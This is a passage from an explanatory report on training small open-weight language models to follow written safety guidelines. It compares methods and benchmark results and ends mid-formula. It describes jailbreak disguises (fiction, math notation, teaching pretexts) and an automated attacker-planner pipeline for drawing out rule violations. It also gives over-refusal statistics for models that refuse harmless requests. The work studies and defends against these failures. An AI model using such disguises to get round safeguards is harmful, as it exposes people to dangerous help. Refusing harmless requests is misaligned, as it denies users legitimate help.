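# Training small language models to behave safely with synthetic data written under guidelines, and comparing them with large proprietary models

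## Background: small models, written guidelines and safety training

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, which are numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are proprietary, meaning that the companies keep the weights private and sell access through their own services. Other developers release open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. In this report, a small model is an open-weight language model with up to about 20 billion parameters.

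Many developers write down how they want a model to behave. They call the text a constitution, a policy, a set of principles or a model specification; this report calls any such text a guideline. A developer can place the guideline at the start of every conversation, or use it once to produce training data. In the second case, a model answers many requests with the guideline in its context (the text it processes before answering), and the developer then trains a small model on the requests and answers, without the guideline. If the training works, the small model behaves as if the guideline were in its context.

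### Why small open models are a separate problem

Small models get far more downloads than large ones. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 open language models on the hosting platform Hugging Face and found that models under 10 billion parameters account for roughly 75% of downloads. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the open models of OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three Chinese companies combined. Downloads are only a rough measure of use, because automated software tests download small models repeatedly, which inflates the count, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to all its customers adds only one download.

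A provider that runs its own model has other defences besides the model's training. It can screen requests and answers with separate filters, close the accounts of abusers and replace a faulty version for everyone at once. A downloaded model comes with none of these defences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers cannot recall weights once they have released them and cannot make users install a corrected version. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two open models, the smaller with about 20 billion parameters, warns that some developers will have to add safeguards themselves to match the protections around OpenAI's paid service. A hobbyist or small firm that doesn't add them has to rely on the model's training alone.

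A determined attacker can remove a small open model's safe behaviour by training it further. Partly for this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern. Safety training can offer more limited protection in ordinary use, when nobody has tampered with the weights, including against users who disguise a harmful request.

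Small models also have little spare capacity. In their paper on *EASE*, a method presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Shi, Wang and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests and then retested their general abilities. The Llama model of 3 billion parameters fell from 70.2% to 66.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while the Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters lost less than one percentage point. Models on phones and in cars also have little time to answer, and teaching the models to reason about safety first lengthened their replies to simple common-sense questions by about 298 tokens (words or parts of words) on average, from around 30. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional* (2026) found that larger models within the Llama and Qwen families resist harmful requests better, but that parameter count does not reliably predict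 resistance across families.

### Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

In the Anthropic paper *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) described a well-behaved assistant as helpful, honest and harmless. They noted that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict whenever a user wants help with something dangerous. Safety training therefore aims to make a model refuse harmful requests but still answer harmless ones that look similar. Refusing those harmless requests is called over-refusal.

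The two goals need separate tests, because a model that refuses everything would pass any test of the first. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, such as where to buy a can of coke or how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). It also includes 200 unsafe contrasts, made with the smallest possible edits, such as changing killing a process to killing a person. A Llama 2 chat model with 70 billion parameters, running with Meta's original system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), refused 38% of the safe questions outright and partially refused another 21.6%. Single words such as "kill" or "coke" seem to have triggered most of these refusals, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

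Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, had the opposite fault. Without a system prompt, it refused almost none of the safe questions but complied with even the most unsafe ones. When Röttger and colleagues added a guardrail prompt, in effect a very short guideline, the model gave fewer unsafe answers. However, its full refusals of safe questions rose from 0.8% to 9.6%, and its partial refusals from 0.8% to 9.2%. GPT-4, a proprietary model, fully refused 6.4% of the safe questions and all but one of the unsafe ones, so the trade-off between refusing unsafe questions and answering safe ones is not fixed. XSTest is small, and each question is a single English sentence. Röttger and colleagues intended the unsafe questions as a check on the safe ones, not as a full test of safety.

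### How the training works and how researchers score it

Suppose a guideline contains this clause: "Do not help anyone track another adult in secret; say why, and suggest an open alternative." A user asks how to find out where a partner goes after work without the partner noticing. A model could violate the guideline by explaining where to hide a tracking device in a car, or follow it by declining, giving the reason, and suggesting that the couple agree to share their locations by phone.

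To create training data, a developer puts a guideline clause in the context of one model, the teacher, and has it respond to a request. The teacher's answers are called guideline-conditioned data, and the model trained on them is called the student. The teacher and student can be a large model and a small one, or two copies of the same small model, with the guideline only in the teacher's context.

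The simplest kind of training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The student receives the request without the clause, and the training adjusts its weights so that the good answer becomes more probable, token by token. SFT uses no bad answers at all. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both: the developer supplies the good answer as preferred and the tracking advice as rejected. Earlier methods trained a separate reward model to score answers and then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that score well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed that a single loss function can do the work of both steps. For a request $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

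$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training. The first fraction measures how much more probable the good answer has become since training began, and the second does the same for the bad answer. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more probable relative to the bad one.

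After training, researchers must decide which of a model's answers are harmful. Röttger and colleagues read and labelled every answer by hand, because refusals take many forms and the forms differ between models. Larger evaluations use a judge, which is another model or classifier, to label the answers. Judges include Llama-Guard-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which classify text against any written policy the user supplies. Researchers use the judge's labels to compute the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer. If 50 of 1,000 harmful requests receive harmful answers, such as tracking advice, the ASR is 5%, and a lower ASR is safer. Many of the requests are jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request, for instance as a scene in a novel. The ASR does not show whether a model also refuses harmless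 requests, such as helping a user find his own lost phone. Researchers need a separate test to measure this over-refusal.

### From prompts to trained-in guidelines, 2021 to 2024

The idea of training a text into a model's weights came from the drawbacks of keeping the text in the context. Askell and colleagues had found that a plain language model behaved much better when its context began with 14 invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, some 4,600 words in all. But the conversations took up room in the context and required extra computation at every use. On programming tests, they also made the smaller models perform worse, though models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved.

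Training directly on the conversations would not have had the same effect, as a toy case of theirs makes clear. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its context will expect 64 next. A model that has trained on that list has learned that such lists occur, and has no reason to begin a new text with 64. Askell and colleagues therefore trained the model to reproduce its own predictions as they would be with the prompt present, and called this context distillation. The loss is

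$$L(\theta)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where $C$ is the fixed prompt, $X$ is text from a large general collection, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ the model in training. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it reaches zero when the new model predicts without the prompt exactly what the old one predicted with it. On a test for toxic language the distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones. Human raters slightly preferred the prompted versions, in about 53% of comparisons. For small models there was a less welcome result: when the input was itself toxic, both techniques helped less at smaller sizes, and the larger reductions appeared only at around 12 billion parameters.

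The 2021 prompt contained examples but no rules. In *Constitutional AI*, also from Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used written principles to train a model. They gave a helpful but unguarded model requests that were likely to draw harmful answers. When asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model recommended an app. They then instructed it to criticise its answer using a principle and rewrite it. The rewritten answer advised against the break-in, citing privacy and the law. They produced four rounds of revision for each of about 183,000 requests, drawing principles at random from a set of 16, and used the revisions for SFT. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers according to a principle, and its choices replaced human judgements of harm in reinforcement learning. People still judged helpfulness.

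Crowdworkers rated the resulting 52-billion-parameter model as more harmless than one trained on human judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness. The comparison somewhat favoured the new model, because raters were told to prefer answers that engaged with the request over evasive ones, and the older model had been trained on data that rewarded evasion. Some overtrained models scolded users or added stock phrases of reassurance. The main runs used a model much larger than a small model, and only later experiments established how much of the procedure works at a few billion parameters.

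Constitutional AI needed a model that had already learned from human feedback. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced Self-Align, a method that starts instead from a raw model, LLaMA-65B. The model is given 16 principles and five worked examples in its context, and for each request it notes which principles apply before answering. Sun and colleagues then removed the principles, examples and notes and fine-tuned the same model on the remaining requests and answers, a step they called principle engraving. People wrote fewer than 300 lines of text for the whole process. On a test of picking the more harmless of two given answers, accuracy rose from 71% to 91%, compared with 95% for ChatGPT. However, picking an answer is easier than writing one, and Sun and colleagues found that the finished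 model sometimes broke its principles.

In that recipe, the student learns from behaviour alone and has to infer the rules behind it. Melody Guan and colleagues taught the model the rules directly in OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024). They put the relevant part of a safety specification in the system prompt of a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. They then removed the specification from the prompt but kept the reasoning that cited it. SFT on these records teaches the model both the rules and the habit of applying them. Reinforcement learning follows, using a reward model that can see the specification. OpenAI reported that its o1 model resisted jailbreaks better and refused fewer safe XSTest questions than GPT-4o and two rival proprietary models. Because o1 differs from those models in many ways besides its safety training, the comparison cannot show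 how much of the gain came from the method.

Work on small models since 2025 reuses methods from these four projects. Shi and colleagues, for example, gave a reasoning teacher of 14 billion parameters harmful requests along with the policy for each category of harm. They then removed the policy and trained students of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on the teacher's reasoning and answers. Next, they taught the students to reason only when a request resembled a jailbreak that had worked before. On a set of disguised requests, the ASR for the Qwen student of 3 billion parameters started at 46.7%. Plain refusal training reduced it to 18.5%, their version of deliberative alignment to 11.2%, and the full method to 5.4%, with the full method keeping replies to harmless questions as short as before. These are large effects for a very small model, but Llama-Guard-3-8B both filtered the training answers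 and scored the results, so a kind of harm it fails to detect could enter the training data without affecting the ASR.

Any small model trained in this way therefore raises two questions. The first is whether the student follows the guideline on requests unlike those it trained on, and continues to do so after further use and training. The second is whether the measurements of this behaviour are reliable, since they depend on fixed sets of requests and on judges that make errors.

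## How a written guideline is turned into training data

Training requires requests paired with answers, so developers have to convert a written guideline into that form. They split the guideline into rules, generate requests that test the rules, and have a teacher model answer with the guideline in its context. They then filter the answers, delete the guideline from the remaining examples, and train the student model on them. Each step can introduce errors that the student will learn, and the developers' choices limit what a later test of the student can prove.

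### One rule on its way to a training example

Suppose the clause on secret tracking is part of a longer passage: "Protect people's privacy. Do not help anyone track another adult in secret; say why, and suggest an open alternative. Explaining how to find a hidden tracker is fine." The developer first splits this passage into rules. The opening sentence is too vague to test on its own, since a judge could not tell which answers break it. The developer keeps the other two sentences together as one rule, because using the prohibition without its exception may lead a model to refuse to help a woman who wants to know whether her former husband has hidden a tracker in her car.

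Next, the developer needs requests. Some should break the rule openly, such as one from a user who wants to track a partner's movements secretly. Others should hide the same aim behind a story or a professional pretext. The developer also needs harmless requests that look similar, like the woman's question about her car. People can write a few of each kind, and a model can then write hundreds more in the same style. The model will sometimes write a harmless request, such as one about tracking a parcel, when it should write a harmful one. Having a model then label each new request as harmful or harmless catches some of these errors.

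The teacher then receives the rule, a request and an instruction to follow the rule. For the user who wants to follow a partner, it might write three answers. The first declines, gives the reason and suggests an open alternative. The second consists only of "Sorry, I can't help with that." The third repeats the rule but then describes where to hide a tracker. Only the first follows the whole rule. A filter that searches for the word "sorry" would keep the second answer and might lose the first, whereas a judge model with the rule in its context could tell them apart. For the question about the car, the filter has to discard refusals instead. The student learns from the answers that pass the filter, so if these are all curt refusals, it will learn to refuse curtly even when the guideline asks for more.

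The developer now deletes the rule from the example, leaving the user's request and the chosen answer. The developer must also remove phrases such as "under the rule above", because the student will have no rule in its context. However, developers of reasoning models often keep mentions of the policy in the teacher's reasoning, as in deliberative alignment, so that the student learns to recall the policy.

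Finally, the developer trains the student, either by SFT on the good answer alone or by DPO, which also uses the answer about hiding places as the rejected one. Some methods correct the student's own answers instead of using fixed ones. Once the student has been trained on a few hundred examples for this and other rules, the developer tests it on new requests, such as one from a man who wants to secretly find out where his adult daughter spends her evenings. If the same model wrote both the training and the test requests, a good score may partly reflect the student's familiarity with that model's style.

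Three research teams have built complete pipelines for turning a guideline into training data and tried them on small models. SpecAlign uses a guideline from OpenAI, SGASA uses one generated by the student model, and STAR-1 uses one compiled from the usage policies of several companies.

### SpecAlign: pairs from a search for violations

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Specalign*, took their rules from the OpenAI Model Spec, a long public document on how the company's models should behave. Their list contains about 150 short rules, which range from a ban on erotica and gore to advice on formatting mathematics. Each rule carries four tags:

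- **Direction** records whether the rule demands something or forbids it.
- **Stage** records whether it concerns the model's basic mission, the reading of the request, the content of the answer or a final check.
- **Domain** names the topic, such as privacy or truthfulness.
- **Family** groups rules with similar meanings, which a clustering algorithm finds.

GPT-4o-mini assigned the directions and domains. People checked two samples of 64 rules and agreed with 97.6% of its directions and 94.6% of its domains. Two annotators assigned the stages by hand.

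SpecAlign trains on sets of 8 to 13 rules drawn from the full list, and each set serves as the guideline for one imaginary deployment. Every set includes at least one rule from each stage, and the sampling limits the share of rules that require something. It also favours rules from many domains and different families, so that a set does not contain several versions of the same rule.

Rules in a set can conflict, as when one asks for detailed answers and another forbids medical advice. Wang and colleagues therefore sort them by priority. Rule $r_i$ outranks rule $r_j$ if

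$$(s_i, d_i, x_i, p_i) >_{\mathrm{lex}} (s_j, d_j, x_j, p_j)$$

where $s$ is the stage, $d$ the direction, $x$ whether the rule has exceptions, and $p$ how specific it is. The comparison works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters are equal. Earlier stages outrank later ones. Within a stage, absolute prohibitions outrank other prohibitions, which outrank positive demands. Rules with exceptions then come before rules without, and detailed rules before brief ones.

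This order does not always put safety above helpfulness. The tracking rule would count as a prohibition at the content stage, so it would rank below any demand about how to interpret the request. In the only specification that the paper prints in full, rule 2 is to show "big-picture thinking" about the user's long-term goals, and rule 5 is the ban on erotica and gore. The priorities also have less influence than the design suggests. The judge of the training data must count a violation if an answer breaks any rule, and the test judge must score each rule separately, so an answer that rightly breaks a minor rule to follow a major one loses marks.

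To produce training pairs, several models search for requests that lead to violations:

1. A planner, GPT-4o, receives the specification, a starting scenario related to one rule and a few earlier successes, and drafts a strategy.
2. An attacker, also GPT-4o, turns the strategy into a natural-sounding request.
3. A defender, the much cheaper GLM-4.5-Air, answers the request.
4. GPT-5.2 checks the answer against the rules. If it finds a violation, the answer becomes the rejected half of a pair.
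5. The model that is to be trained answers the same request with the specification in its context, and this answer becomes the preferred half.

If GPT-5.2 finds no violation, the attacker tries again. After five failed rounds, the pipeline drops the scenario. The attacker and defender swap roles after each success. The pipeline stores up to 1,000 successful attacks, adding only those that are sufficiently new, to keep the planner from repeating itself. One pair costs about four US cents, so 720 pairs cost less than 30 dollars.

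The filter removes requests that never led to a violation. The published algorithm has no corresponding check on the preferred answer, so if a small model ignores a rule even with the specification in its context, its answer can enter the data as a good example. The defender is instructed to be helpful, safe and responsible but is not given the rules. Some of its violations therefore occur because it doesn't know what the specification requires, such as keeping refusals to one sentence. Wang and colleagues wanted a defender that fails fairly often, because a robust one such as GPT-5.2 yielded few pairs. They chose the GLM family, whose failures were also close in wording to the preferred answers. Such pairs should teach the student the boundary between following and breaking the specification, rather than a difference in style between two models.

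One of their examples shows how fine that boundary can be. In it, the head of a failing clinic is asked how to secure a donation from someone who wants priority care for a private client. The defender recommends treating patients by medical need, being open about decisions, negotiating with the donor, and considering community trust and the clinic's long-term mission. GPT-5.2 called the answer ethical and safe but recorded a minor violation because the answer lacked explicit big-picture thinking about the user's long-term goals. DPO then pushes the student away from an answer that many readers would accept.

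To check the labels, two doctoral students and GPT-5.2 rated a sample of finished pairs, and all three agreed on 93.7% of them. The paper does not report what share of the labels they found correct. GPT-5.2 had also judged the answers during generation, so it was hardly an independent rater.

Wang and colleagues built ten specifications and trained three small models on each. They first trained the models on about 4,000 instructions without safety content, then on a 1:3 mix of SFT and DPO data. GPT-4o-mini measured compliance by scoring each test answer from 0 to 1 on every rule.

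| Specification | Training pairs | Llama-3.1-8B, before → after | Qwen3-8B, before → after | gpt-oss-20B, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 466 | 0.52 → 0.66 | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.86 → 0.99 |
| 2 | 277 | 0.80 → 0.84 | 0.73 → 0.79 | 0.73 → 0.76 |
| 3 | 636 | 0.70 → 0.77 | 0.97 → 1.00 | 0.83 → 0.99 |
| 4 | 530 | 0.85 → 0.88 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.89 → 0.94 |
| 5 | 395 | 0.74 → 0.86 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.91 → 0.92 |
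| 6 | 704 | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.78 → 0.86 | 0.76 → 0.87 |
| 7 | 580 | 0.80 → 0.84 | 0.95 → 0.98 | 0.89 → 0.97 |
| 8 | 699 | 0.73 → 0.81 | 0.86 → 0.90 | 0.70 → 0.92 |
| 9 | 720 | 0.74 → 0.80 | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.87 → 0.93 |
| 10 | 693 | 0.77 → 0.84 | 0.91 → 0.98 | 0.82 → 0.93 |
| Mean | 570 | 0.73 → 0.80 | 0.89 → 0.93 | 0.83 → 0.92 |

Compliance rose in all 30 cases, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Models trained only on the ordinary instructions scored lower, so those instructions alone do not explain the gain either. The elaborate search seems to help but is not essential. Versions without the team of agents, the store of attacks or the role swaps still beat the untrained model, but by a smaller margin.

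The ten results may be less independent than they appear in the table. An appendix mentions a warm-up on 2,000 preferred answers, more than any single specification supplied, so the answers may have come from several specifications. The training and test data are also only partly separate. The test cases are based on the same specification as the training pairs, and GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4.5-Air and Grok-4.1 were among the models that helped build them. GLM-4.5-Air also played the defender in the training data, and GPT-4o-mini graded the tests.

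Many of the rules concern tone, format or accuracy, so a model can follow them and still be unsafe. On Beaver-Unsafe, a set of harmful requests, the original Llama model gave unsafe answers 59% of the time, and the ten trained versions did so 42% to 59% of the time. On FalseReject, a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, the trained versions answered 76% to 83% of the requests, up from 61% for the original. Each test appears to contain only 59 requests, because nearly all the percentages are multiples of 1/59. With so few requests, a single answer changes the result by 1.7 points.

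### SGASA: a guideline the model writes for itself

SpecAlign needs an existing guideline. When a new style of jailbreak appears, a developer may have only a few examples and no rule that covers them. *Self-Guided Defense* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes SGASA (Synthesized Guideline-based Adaptive Safety Alignment) for this situation. The model being protected writes its own guideline, training requests and answers. The paper tests the method on two reasoning models, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, both of which DeepSeek had trained on the output of its much larger model R1.

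The process starts with ten requests, five harmful and five similar but harmless. The model compares them and writes a guideline on how to tell the two kinds apart, what sort of attack the harmful ones represent, and how to answer each kind. It then tests the guideline on the same ten requests. A guideline passes if the model refuses the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones, with phrases such as "sorry" or "cannot assist" counted as signs of refusal. Because the test reuses the requests the guideline was written from, passing shows only that the guideline works on them. Wang and colleagues kept ten guidelines for each set of examples.

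The model next writes about 5,000 new requests in the style of the originals. It generates harmful and harmless requests separately, then discards any that do not match their intended label. It answers the rest with a randomly chosen guideline in its context. For harmful requests, a filter keeps only refusals. For harmless ones, the model scores several candidate answers and keeps the best. SFT uses 250 examples of each kind, with the guideline removed. The fine-tuned model then answers more requests, again without the guideline, and DPO uses 200 pairs, each made up of a refusal and a helpful answer. The refusal is the preferred answer for a harmful request and the rejected answer for a harmless one.

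No stronger model or human checks any of this material. GPT-4o serves as an outside judge only at the test stage. If the model misclassifies a harmful request as harmless, the resulting data can train it to answer that request. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such data can reproduce the model's own blind spots.

The evaluation used three test sets of disguised requests. WildJailbreak uses varied disguises, MathPrompt restates requests in mathematical notation, and MaliciousEducator presents them as teaching material. For the Llama model, the table shows the share of harmful requests it answered safely, followed by the share of harmless requests it did not refuse.

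| Test set | Requests (harmful + harmless) | Untrained | Guideline in context | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 210 + 210 | 54.3% / 99.0% | 80.5% / 90.5% | 89.0% / 83.8% | 90.0% / 86.5% |
| MathPrompt | 150 + 150 | 69.6% / 100% | 68.0% / 99.3% | 77.7% / 83.8% | 92.7% / 92.7% |
| MaliciousEducator | 45 + 45 | 17.8% / 100% | 62.2% / 88.9% | 82.2% / 97.8% | 82.2% / 100% |

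On all three sets, the model resisted harmful requests better after SFT than it had with the guideline in its context. Pure context distillation aims only to match the prompted model. The filter probably explains the difference, because it discarded the prompted model's failures and the student learned only from successful refusals. A version of Self-Align, in which the model trained on its own top-ranked answers, left the Llama model at 54.3% on WildJailbreak, the same score as before training. Training on self-generated answers is therefore not enough, but that baseline lacked both the written guideline and the strict filter for refusals, so the result does not establish which of the two mattered more.

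SFT alone had mixed results. On MathPrompt, both models refused so many more harmless requests that their average over the two measures fell, from 0.848 to 0.807 for Llama and from 0.814 to 0.800 for Qwen. DPO reversed most of this damage. On WildJailbreak, however, the Llama model still refused about one harmless request in seven after DPO, compared with one in a hundred before training. A developer can adjust the balance between safety and answering harmless requests by changing the mix of DPO data. When harmless requests made up a larger part of that data, safety on WildJailbreak fell from 91.4% to 87.6%, while the share of harmless requests that were not refused rose from 84.3% to 88.6%. Results improved as the number of SFT examples increased from 200 to 800, then slipped slightly at 1,000.

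In these comparisons, the test requests and the ten starting examples are different items from the same dataset, so Wang and colleagues also trained on one dataset and tested on another. A Llama model whose ten starting examples came from WildJailbreak answered 90.7% of the harmful MathPrompt requests safely and refused none of the harmless ones, a better balance than the model that started from MathPrompt examples. The gains are therefore not limited to one style of disguise. The MaliciousEducator results are weaker evidence because one answer out of 45 changes the score by more than two percentage points.

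The student can still refer to the deleted guideline. In one published example, the trained Llama model reasons that it needs to "assess the safety guidelines provided" and then refuses, although its context contains no guideline. The teacher's reasoning had mentioned the guideline, and the student learned to mention it as well as to refuse.

### STAR-1: a thousand examples from half a million requests

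SGASA uses only ten examples, whereas *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) starts with far more material than it needs. The team collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 existing datasets, some written by people and some by models. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates left 40,961. The team sorted harm into eight categories, such as privacy, self-harm and criminal behaviour, and wrote a policy for each, drawing on the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Each policy states an objective and lists rules for answering. The policy on privacy, for instance, requires the model to refuse to leak personal information.

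GPT-4o assigned each request to one or more categories. DeepSeek-R1 then received the request with the matching policy and wrote its reasoning and an answer. In one example, a user wants to find witnesses' home addresses to threaten them. R1 concludes in its reasoning that the harassment policy applies and that its first section requires a refusal, then answers with a brief refusal. The training example omits the policy but keeps this reasoning.

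GPT-4o also filtered the examples, scoring each from 0 to 10 on three criteria: whether the reasoning and answer were safe and helpful, whether they applied only the relevant rules, and whether the reasoning was logical and matched the answer. Only 2,368 examples, about 6% of the requests, got full marks on all three and were kept.

A last step reduced this number to 1,000 without letting a few sources or categories dominate. For an example $x$, let $p_s(x)$ be the share of the current data that comes from the same source, and $p_c(x)$ the share in the same category. If both shares are at least average, the example receives the discard score

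$$P_{\mathrm{discard}}(x)=p_s(x)\cdot p_c(x)$$

and otherwise the score is zero. An example whose source supplies 20% of the data and whose category makes up 30% scores 0.06. The procedure repeatedly removes the example with the highest score until 1,000 remain. The earlier selection also excluded requests that fitted none of the eight categories, including politically disputed ones that countries treat differently. STAR-1 therefore teaches refusal in cases of broad agreement and offers little guidance on contested ones.

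Training takes only 40 updates of the weights, or 45 minutes on eight graphics cards for a model of 8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues trained five reasoning models that DeepSeek had derived from R1's output, four of them small. The table shows the average share of safe answers (100% minus the ASR) on four sets of harmful requests, and the average score on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge. The second column gives the safety of the standard "Instruct" model of the same family and size, which had its own safety training.

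| Model | Standard Instruct version, safety | Reasoning model, safety before → after | Reasoning model, ability before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 81.6% | 35.8% → 90.3% | 44.2% → 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 80.7% | 45.4% → 93.3% | 60.4% → 57.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 85.0% | 55.7% → 94.6% | 56.3% → 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 86.5% | 64.5% → 95.6% | 70.2% → 68.8% |

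These gains of 31 to 55 points are large partly because the reasoning models started out so unsafe. Training three of the Instruct models on the same data raised their safety by 6 to 13 points.

Training and testing are separated more cleanly than in SpecAlign. GPT-4o filtered the training data, while Llama Guard judged the test answers. In the extended version of the paper, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) report removing training requests that resembled test requests. They looked for shared runs of eight words, similar vocabulary, and similar meaning as measured by a small language model. This removes close copies but can miss two requests that have the same harmful aim and pursue it in very different ways.

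Because all 1,000 examples involve harmful requests, the trained models refused too many harmless ones. Two of them averaged 68.9% on XSTest, which measures how often a model answers harmless requests, with a partial refusal counting as half an answer. To correct this, the team had GPT-4o turn the harmful requests into harmless ones with a similar structure. R1 answered them, and GPT-4o kept the 915 examples that were safe, well reasoned and fully helpful. Adding these to the training data raised the XSTest average to 78.1% but lowered the average safety score from 94.0% to 90.3%.

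Training on 1,000 examples with an average score of 7.7 instead of 10 lowered safety from 90.3% to 76.0% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 93.3% to 83.9% for the one with 7 billion. Strict filtering therefore improves safety, at least when the training set is this small. Removing the reasoning and keeping only the answers hurt the smallest model even more, reducing its safety to 54.1%, while the Llama model fell only from 94.6% to 89.5%. The effect was reversed for the Instruct models, which answer without reasoning first, so the best data format depends on the model being trained. The Llama version of these reached 97.7% with answers alone and 91.4% with the reasoning included.

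The effect of the written policy is harder to isolate. Wang and colleagues compared STAR-1 with SafeChain, an earlier set of 40,000 safety examples whose reasoning does not cite policies. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 70.6% when trained on the full SafeChain set and 93.3% when trained on STAR-1. They attribute much of this advantage to reasoning that refers to specific rules, but the two datasets also differ in their requests and in how strictly their makers selected examples. A direct test would have R1 answer the same requests without the policy, apply the same filter for safe answers, and train the same student models on the result.

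## Controlled experiments on how the guideline is trained into the model

SpecAlign, SGASA and STAR-1 each pair one way of making data with one way of training on it, so their results cannot show how much the training method itself matters. Researchers can test this by giving copies of one small model the same guideline in different ways. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways on models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters: leaving the guideline in the prompt, SFT on answers that follow it, reinforcement learning with a reward based on it, and on-policy self-distillation. In on-policy self-distillation, the model being trained writes an answer without the guideline, and a copy of the model with the guideline in its context supplies a correction for every token.

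### Correcting the student's own answers

PolicyAlign applies a general method from *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) to safety. It differs from SFT in the text the student trains on. For a request about secretly following a partner, SFT might train the student on a complete refusal written in advance. But if the untrained student tends to begin with "Sure, you could", no training example shows what should come after those words.

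On-policy self-distillation covers such cases because it starts from what the student actually writes. The teacher processes the guideline, the request and the student's answer, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "Sure, you could", it might favour "ask" over "hide". Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;\hat y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{T}}(\cdot\mid x,C,\hat y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

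Here $x$ is a request from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, $\hat y$ is the answer that the student samples, $n$ is its length in tokens, and $\hat y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. The student is $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, and the teacher is $\pi_{\mathrm{T}}$. The guideline $C$ appears only in the teacher's context. The dot stands for all possible next tokens, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the gap between the two sets of probabilities, as in context distillation, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over requests and sampled answers.

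The order of the two models inside $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ matters. Askell and colleagues put the prompted model first in their context distillation, an order called forward KL. PolicyAlign puts the student first, which gives reverse KL:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{T}})=\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_{\mathrm{T}}(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the possible next tokens. Suppose that an answer can open in only three ways: with a refusal, with a suggestion of something safer, or with compliance. The invented figures below compare two students with the same teacher.

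| | Refusal | Safer suggestion | Compliance | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% | | |
| Student A | 98% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| Student B | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.88 | 0.22 |

Reverse KL favours student A, which almost never complies but has nearly lost the second acceptable opening, while forward KL favours student B, which has kept both but complies one time in five. Wu and colleagues did not test forward KL. They chose reverse KL because they care more about keeping the student away from answers that break the guideline than about whether it can produce every good answer.

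The teacher and student start as the same model. After each update, the teacher's weights become 99% of their old values plus 1% of the student's, so the teacher changes slowly as the student improves. After the 50 updates of the main experiments, the original model still contributes about 60% of the teacher's weights. Training a 7-billion-parameter model takes about ten hours on one A100 graphics card.

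### Selecting requests on which the guideline makes a difference

The guideline in the main experiments is an adapted version of a risk profile for generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A large model such as GPT-5.4 writes requests that violate it. Many of these are of little use, because the student already refuses them, so Wu and colleagues rank them by a policy sensitivity score:

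$$s(x)=\bar\ell_\theta(y_S\mid x)-\bar\ell_\theta(y_T\mid x)$$

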